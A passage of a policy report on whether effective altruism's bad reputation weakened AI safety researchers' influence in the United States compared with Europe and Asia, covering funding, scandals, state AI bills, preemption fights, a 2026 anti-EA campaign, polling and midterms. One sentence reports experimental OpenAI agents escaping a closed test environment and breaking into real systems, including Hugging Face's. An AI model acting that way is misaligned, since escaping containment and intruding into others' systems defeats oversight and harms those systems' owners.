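# AI safety researchers' influence outside the United States and the reputation of effective altruism

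## What is being compared, and what counts as influence?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how people can do the most good with their money and time. It began in Oxford around 2009. Its most familiar advice is to give to cheap, well-tested charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets in Africa. Part of the movement instead prioritizes preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and foundations and people linked to EA have funded and staffed much of that work for about a decade.

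Two scandals damaged the reputation of effective altruism (EA). In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of EA's most famous donors, collapsed in a fraud. A year later the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, and some people in the technology industry blamed EA. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States, eventually including federal officials, have used the EA label against people who want safety rules. Safety researchers, in this report, are people who study or advocate ways to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, whether or not they are connected to EA. While EA's reputation was suffering, they were helping to write codes and reports and to build public institutes in Europe and Asia. The contrast suggests a test. If a bad reputation reduced safety researchers' influence, they should have had more influence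 in places where few people knew of that reputation.

### How a charity movement came to fund AI safety

In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can at Oxford, a society whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had already left finance to found GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good a dollar does. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes EA as a transnational movement rather than a Californian one. EA's roots in both Britain and the United States complicate any contrast between America and "abroad".

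EA organisations choose among causes by asking how large a problem is, how much good extra money would do, and how little others already spend on it. AI risk can rank above malaria on those criteria, but the argument for that ranking usually relies on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. If trillions of people might yet live, even a tiny cut in the chance of human extinction has an enormous expected value. At least one person in the movement distrusted such figures, telling Taillandier and colleagues in an interview that they were "kind of like magic numbers".

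The ideas about AI itself came from two small research groups, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of them, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and it turned to countering the dangers only in 2005. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

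EA's largest funder was slow to support AI safety research. In 2011 Karnofsky would not recommend a grant to MIRI because, although he shared many of its views, he saw few people with relevant expertise endorsing its work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, changed course. According to Taillandier and colleagues, informal conversations with researchers and investors, an open letter, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led to the change. Karnofsky concluded that no established field held the relevant expertise, so nobody was clearly better qualified than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. From 2016 to 2023, Open Philanthropy granted over $270 million for AI safety research, including $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit at the time.

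When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it took credit for having "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Funders tend to overstate their own role, but this one is clearly a major funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of donors, puts its expected AI safety giving for 2026 at about $1 billion, against $250 million for the next largest, the OpenAI Foundation. Its funding also kept growing after the scandals. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. If safety researchers lost political influence over those years, a general shortage of funds is a poor explanation.

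People matter here as much as money. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. A typical member might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the same forums. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to them for solutions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' study to describe a fairly small group with outsized influence on policy.

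### The FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

EA had critics well before its scandals. In October 2022 MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* collected complaints that the movement was too white, too technocratic and too close to billionaires. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, said in the article that a few funders who shared an ideology selected for ideas they already liked. These arguments were mostly among academics and people in philanthropy.

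The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX gave critics of effective altruism (EA) a prominent target in its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a celebrated case of "earning to give", the EA practice of getting rich in order to donate. By June 2022 his FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, some of them for AI alignment. In November the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding his customers. In a December essay in Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru (2022) moved directly from the scandal to EA's hold on the AI research agenda.

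*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up of surveys posted on the EA Forum in June 2023, suggests that the collapse damaged EA's reputation most among its own members. Their satisfaction with the movement fell by between half a point and a point on a ten-point scale, and over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* show that satisfaction fell at every level of engagement. A year later, according to *Updates on community health survey results*, trust in the main organisations had fallen slightly further, and 6.3% of respondents had permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects.

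Most Americans had never heard of EA, and about 99% of those who had did not mention FTX. Among 233 students who had come across EA, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. But people who knew of both EA and FTX thought much worse of EA, by about one and a half standard deviations, though that estimate is very uncertain. This figure is probably the one that matters for politics, because legislators' aides and lobbyists are far more likely than the average voter to know both names. The compilers had heard that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" and found this plausible, but it is hearsay, and none of the surveys sampled policymakers specifically.

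The second blow concerned AI directly. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying publicly that he had not been candid with it. He returned within days. While the outcome was still open, Roberts (2023) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that at least two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, but that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. This linked EA and AI safety in a single charge. FTX had already given people a reason to distrust EA's donors, and the OpenAI affair gave investors and founders a reason to see EA as a danger to their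 own companies.

### Four levels of influence

People use "influence" for anything from an invitation to a statute, which makes it easy to declare victory. The comparison needs a finer yardstick:

- Access is a seat at the table, such as a post in a ministry or a place in a drafting group.
- Text means that a document adopts the researchers' ideas.
- Force means that the law obliges someone to act on them.
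- Conduct means that companies act differently from how they would have acted anyway.

Suppose a country's technology ministry convenes a panel on advanced AI and gives two of the twelve seats to the Millbrook Institute, an invented safety group. Millbrook now has access. Its members argue that developers should test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and should delay release if the results are bad. The panel agrees, and the ministry copies the recommendation almost word for word into its national guidelines, so Millbrook has text too. But the guidelines are voluntary and parliament never takes up a bill, so no regulator can punish a company for ignoring them, and Millbrook has not won force. The country's largest developer publicly endorses the guidelines but tests its next model for only a week before release, as it did the year before, so Millbrook has not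 changed conduct either.

The levels need not come in order. A researcher can persuade a company's engineers to test better without any document or law, and a law can require only what companies already do. Text is the easiest level to overcount, because a ministry may publish a sentence that its officials would have written anyway.

Real claims of success often stop where Millbrook did. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists what the funder's grants have achieved. The International AI Safety Report cites Epoch AI, a research group the funder supports. Britain's AI Security Institute works on methods pioneered by Redwood Research, another grantee. Graduates of a course funded by Coefficient Giving work at the United Nations. These are all examples of access or text. Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on the most capable ("frontier")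 models before release, comes closer to conduct, but the funder names no case in which a result led a company to hold back or change a model.

### Ties, visibility and penalty

Having an EA tie, being known to have one, and suffering for it are separate facts, but arguments about reputation tend to confuse them. A tie is a documented link to EA, such as funding, employment or self-description. It does not prove shared belief, let alone coordination. A grant from Coefficient Giving counts as a tie because, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, the funder supports the EA community as well as AI safety. Whether people notice a tie depends partly on the EA label's salience, meaning how widely people in a given place know the label and how often they use it in political argument. EA stigma is the loss of trust or access that a person or proposal suffers because of the association.

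A person with a visible tie to effective altruism can lose for some other reason. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million in support from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had established. He lost the Democratic primary, months before FTX fell. According to MIT Technology Review, locals were put off by the crypto money, the expensive advertising and a candidate few of them had met. One called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Probably few of them were voting against effective altruism.

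An organisation can also be visibly tied to effective altruism without being penalised for it. Taillandier and colleagues mention that in 2024, after both scandals, Britain's science and technology ministry partnered with Open Philanthropy on a £5 million programme of research grants.

Ties to EA can also become harder to see. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Stigma may be part of the reason, but the essay's explanation is that these people think EA's ideas have served their purpose and want political alliances too broad for a niche ideology.

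Organisations outside the United States have a further reason, unrelated to EA, to keep their distance from the main funder. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, many think tanks in other countries did not take Open Philanthropy's money because they did not want to appear to be under the influence of an American organisation. Coefficient Giving accepts this and says that groups working on European policy benefit from identifiably European funders. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish arms and pools money from donors in several countries, now funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia. So a think tank in Brussels with no visible EA money may be trying to avoid the appearance of American influence rather than an association with EA.

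Much of the work is also done out of public view. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He funded some of them, so he has an interest in thinking this. His examples are still suggestive, because they include export controls on chips, where the United States has led and the rules have legal force, as well as the network of AI safety institutes and the draft EU code. If he is right, low visibility may have helped in the United States as well as abroad.

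For these reasons, a lack of attacks on safety researchers as effective altruists is hard to interpret. The researchers may have few ties to the movement, their ties may be unknown, or people may know about the ties and not care. The simple test applies only where the ties exist and are unknown.

### The cases

The cases differ both in how well people knew EA and in what was at stake. The American fights concerned binding law most directly.

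- In the United States, safety advocates have pressed for laws on frontier AI and resisted preemption, meaning federal measures that override or block state laws.
- In the European Union, they helped to draft the code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment for governments, which experts from many countries write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
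- In Britain, safety researchers took posts in a new government body that tests advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).
- In Asia, several governments, including those of Japan, Singapore and South Korea, have set up AI safety institutes of their own.

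## How was effective altruism used against safety advocates in the United States?

### Salaries, grants and a contested appointment

The first American fight was over government staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers inside the federal government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small non-profit founded the year before. Horizon's fellows worked for senators drafting AI legislation, for congressional committees, and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades, since few offices can afford technical staff, but the critics in Politico's article objected to this funder in particular. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Some also thought that licensing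 advanced AI, which some people in the same network supported, would protect the biggest developers. Horizon denied pushing a funder's agenda.

In December Politico reported on RAND, a large research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. By the measure used in this report, that counted as access, text and some force. The order was in force for less than fifteen months, because Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

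The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up America's AI safety institute. They worried that NIST would give research money to safety groups without proper competition, and said that researchers in the field cited each other too much and faced too little outside criticism. Their complaint was about the quality of the research, and people other than EA's opponents made it too.

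In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. Christiano had helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, and his qualifications were hardly in doubt. The staff reportedly feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him in April anyway. If the sources were right, his EA ties carried real stigma inside the agency but did not keep him from getting the job. However, cases like this reach the press only when a candidate is considered, so news reports would miss anyone whom an official had quietly left off the list.

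### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt to give AI safety measures the force of law. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose negligence led to a catastrophe. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded.

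OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would push companies out of California, that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill would hold those who released open models responsible for what others did with them. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents also brought up EA. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group formed that year to fight AI regulation, campaigned against the bill, and critics on social media presented it as the project of a "doomer" movement (one that expects AI to end in disaster) with a single rich patron.

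The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He did not mention EA, but that is weak evidence that EA's reputation didn't sway him, because a governor would be unlikely to cite a sponsor's reputation in a veto message even if it had. His actions the following year are better evidence.

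### A Senate vote and two state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and the music industry, which wanted to keep state laws against cloned voices. EA barely figured in the public argument. The vote was a victory for safety advocates because it kept states free to act, but it imposed no duties on companies, and safety advocates probably don't deserve most of the credit.

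Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, that September. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. It left out the audits and the liability for catastrophe that had drawn the most criticism in SB 1047, and a panel of experts whom Newsom appointed had recommended something close to the new version. Two of its sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, and EA's reputation had not noticeably recovered in the year since Newsom rejected that bill. The changes in the bill's contents therefore explain his different decision better than the EA label does.

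New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Both laws are binding, but their effect on conduct is probably modest so far, since the leading developers were already publishing the kind of safety plans the laws require.

By then, opponents of safety advocates were using several associations against them at once. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into rules that would burden its smaller rivals. OpenAI suspected that Encode was associated with Elon Musk and, in its lawsuit against him, sent the group a subpoena that asked about SB 53, among other things.

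### Where preemption stands

Supporters of preemption failed in the Senate in July 2025, and failed again when they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the federal actions that followed. The White House acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

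None of these is a statute, and opponents dispute that the president or an agency can cancel a state law. The pressure can still work without a court ruling. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over it. Before any court decided the matter, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving notice.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a compromise draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days. So did a safety group, which said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan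 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are roughly the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to go to a Democratic House in January. As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and the leading bill is changing in the direction that safety advocates want.

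### The campaign of September 2026

Until 2026 the people who attacked EA in American AI politics were mostly investors and online commentators, and occasionally officials. That September the federal government made attacking EA a theme. The events leading up to this began on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into real systems, including Hugging Face's. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) puts the number of agents at more than 1,200. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the incident, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking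 the government to slow the automation of AI research.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by late September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the general idea. Legislators began to call for regulation.

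The administration responded within a week. On Monday 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, along with those of Sacks, by then a former AI czar, who argued that groups linked to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States against its competitors. Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

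By the following week, the target was Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. For *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who worked outside it. The adviser claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' interest in animal welfare. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who had built the network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

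Some of this is accurate. As Scribner notes, Time had found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But the memo wrongly placed Amodei among the movement's founders. Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts founded EA, and both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. Anthropic has tried for some time to distance itself from the label. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology."

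### Who promoted the attacks?

With the help of AI tools, Johnston searched X for keywords and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts that were pushing the criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Among other things, the accounts called EA a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and claimed that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had been around for a long time, and the use of each jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation.

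Johnston concludes that accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated or amplified a large part of the campaign. He names Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast *All-In*, Alliance for the Future, and two political groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found that people with no known link to the industry posted heavily, as did a few on the left who see talk of catastrophe as marketing.

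The ties are probably the strongest part of Johnston's case, because they show that people with money at stake promoted the attacks. The data cannot show how large a part those people played. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so his sample can't be used to estimate their share of all hostile posts. The jump after 8 September would also be expected if the same viral thread had simply annoyed many people. Johnston sympathizes with the people under attack, but he concedes that safety groups are well funded too and deserve the scepticism due to any powerful interest.

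A month later, The Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to EA, published a mirror image of his article. Wang set out to show that effective altruists had planned the slowdown campaign in advance. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These are clearly EA ties. Other links are weaker, such as a political donation by Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to a committee that Anthropic's money also reaches.

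Wang does not establish that there was a plan. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in themselves, and 1,300 employees of rival laboratories would be hard to direct. Advocates who are already organised will naturally use a shocking event, as the industry's allies did with Coxon's thread.

### What the critics get right about money

Critics of concentrated funding need not allege a conspiracy. At different times Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest donor, has paid for advisers in Senate offices, a research institute that helped draft an executive order, a group that sponsored a state bill, and researchers whose findings the others cite. A legislator who hears the same advice from four such organisations may think that four independent bodies agree. They may all be right and have reached their views honestly, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if, as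 Luke Kemp complained in 2022, funders select for ideas they already like.

Anthropic is a second large funder. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws unless Congress provides adequate safeguards. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own gift. Wang points out that Anthropic is also the largest source of campaign contributions to Obernolte and the second largest to Lieu. A company that wants regulation may believe in it, and may also expect to comply more easily than its competitors.

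The left makes a different complaint from Trump's allies, who see effective altruism (EA) as a threat to the technology industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The stigma therefore extends beyond Republicans, although only they have backed it with the power of the federal government.

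### Did the attacks turn the public?

A Politico poll from mid-September found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That category groups people who are mildly uneasy with people who expect the worst, so the figure shows how widespread the worry is but little about how strong it is. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites the poll as a sign that fear of AI grew after the administration began its attacks. This is doubtful because the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, two days after Trump's remark to Huang. Most of the answers must have come before the attacks could have had much effect. Coxon's thread and the warnings from company leaders are more likely influences.

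Later polls are more useful on this point because the attacks had had more time to affect opinion. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. These surveys asked different questions, so they do not form a trend, but they make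 it hard to believe that calling AI safety an EA cause persuaded most Americans to stop worrying.

People who worry about AI may not base their vote on it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Johnston cites later data from the same firm that suggest AI gained more importance with the public in one week of September than in the whole year before.

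### The midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections, opposed each other over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another of its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

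The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's side got rid of a candidate it disliked but not his position. The attack advertisements focused on Bores's old job at the data company Palantir and its work for the immigration authorities, a damaging association among Manhattan Democrats. The people paying for the advertisements did not think EA was the issue to raise with ordinary voters.

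Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his race for the Utah state senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. In November, Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina and Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive race, lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans with support from either network lost.

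Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, which gives safety advocates a friendlier Congress, whatever its members think of EA. But the result was not a mandate for the safety movement. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of AI's effect to anger about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but voting against a data centre because of electricity bills does not imply a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

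### A cost, or a convenient weapon?

Most of the American record fits the view that people who would have opposed regulation anyway attacked EA because it was convenient. The companies that fought SB 1047 had commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI looked for evidence that Musk was behind Encode, and Leading the Future attacked Bores over Palantir, which suggests that opponents use whatever association will hurt most with a given audience. The administration's treatment of Colorado is stronger evidence. The Justice Department sued over the state's original law, which was mainly about discrimination by automated systems in matters such as hiring and lending. That law came out of consumer protection and civil rights and had essentially no roots in EA.

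The EA association may also have contributed to Anthropic's loss of access to the president. Months before the September campaign, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One of them told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The same officials also thought that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and people from the Biden administration, so the label's effect can't be separated from ordinary partisanship. Anthropic's own behaviour may be better evidence that the association is harmful. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has good reason to know which associations hurt it, and it has worked to shed this one. Forlini also reports a worry that the attacks could break up the agreement on AI rules that had slowly begun to form between the parties. If Republican legislators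 come to see safety testing as an enemy cause, advocates will have lost support in a way that can't be measured by counting vetoes or votes.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Opponents would not have bothered to use EA against safety advocates if the association did no damage, and EA's scandals, unusual moral views and small number of large donors all gave them grounds for criticism. The damage seems to have been greatest where a few people who already distrusted the movement's politics decided whom to meet or hire. It was much smaller in legislatures, where advocates could bring along attorneys general, parents' groups and unions that had nothing to do with EA.

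## Was effective altruism less known or less criticised outside the United States?

Safety researchers abroad could benefit from EA's obscurity only if EA was obscure there, or if the people who had heard of it did not mind it. Good surveys of public awareness of EA exist only for the United States. Elsewhere, the best evidence is what journalists and campaigners wrote in London and Brussels, and how governments reacted.

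### Surveys of the public

Surveys that only ask people whether they have heard of effective altruism (EA) greatly overestimate how many know of it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to EA, showed about 5,600 American adults a list of terms and asked which ones they had heard of. It estimated that 12% of adults would pick effective altruism, but 8% picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. The researchers then asked people who claimed to understand EA to explain it, and threw out copied definitions. Judged generously, the answers suggested that 1 to 2% of American adults knew what EA was, or under 1% by a stricter standard.

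The scandals don't seem to have changed awareness much. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* responded to a 2023 YouGov poll in which 22% of Americans claimed to know the term. From a survey that October, Rethink Priorities estimated that 16% would claim to know it and about 3% would pass a basic check. These results were roughly in line with its polling from spring 2022, before FTX fell. That polling included the 6,130 people surveyed for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*. Awareness was still tiny in the 2025 survey, more than a year after the OpenAI board crisis.

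These numbers weaken the idea that EA's name did less harm abroad because fewer people knew it. If only one or two Americans in a hundred could say what EA was, the British or German public can hardly have known much less. Any real difference in awareness must be among the few people who work in politics, technology and the press. In the 2025 survey, awareness was higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of top-ranked universities, groups that include many congressional aides and startup founders. But Rethink Priorities did not sample officials or journalists separately. Its surveys also predate the federal government's campaign against EA in September 2026, and American awareness is probably higher now.

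Most Americans who knew EA liked it. *Pulse 2024* surveyed 4,890 adults and found that 51% of those who clearly knew what EA was felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. In 2025, 65 to 70% were positive and 20 to 28% negative, depending on how strictly the researchers defined awareness. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two years, and the 2025 figures come from only a few dozen respondents, under 1% of 5,600 people. It also read a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it, and 67% of Democrats liked the idea, compared with 50% of Republicans. The partisan gap therefore existed more than a year before that campaign.

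Rethink Priorities surveyed about 1,200 British adults some time after the July 2024 general election, as part of *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*. Respondents rated how much they liked various ideas on a seven-point scale, so the results don't show how many had heard of EA. AI safety scored 6.00 and reducing global catastrophic risks 5.95. EA was in a middle group with climate action and "effective giving" (5.65). Longtermism came last at 4.75.

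The wording was favourable to EA. Respondents read that it "aims to find the best ways to help others", with no mention of AI, cryptocurrency or billionaires. Even so, people who follow such questions seem to have expected EA to do better. In a play-money prediction market, *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, bettors at one point gave EA a 66% chance of coming out ahead, but it lost. The description of AI safety was also favourable, and few people would object to it: "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." Still, a British minister probably risked no backlash from voters by backing AI safety and would have gained nothing by mentioning EA.

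Nobody appears to have published a survey of awareness in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or Scandinavia that uses the same checks. A Dutch EA organiser, commenting on a later Rethink Priorities report, wrote that the low American figures had prompted his group to commission a survey of the Netherlands. For now, the evidence is only indirect. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* describes a movement growing fast from a small base. It reports that 400 people completed the movement's introductory course in 2022, up from 45 the year before, and that major Dutch publications covered the movement.

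In German-speaking countries, EA was a topic for people who work in charities. Selle (2020) described it as a recent arrival in Germany that was starting to spread. A little later the philanthropy scholar von Schnurbein wrote in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung* that hardly any initiative of recent years had caused so much media attention and debate in the non-profit sector. The practical effect was small. Germans gave about €11.3 million a year by EA's criteria, or about 0.1% of total donations of €11.7 billion. These professionals were arguing about how to give money away, so an official in Berlin who knew EA from that debate would have had no particular reason to connect it with AI, let alone with a plot to slow AI down.

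### Britain

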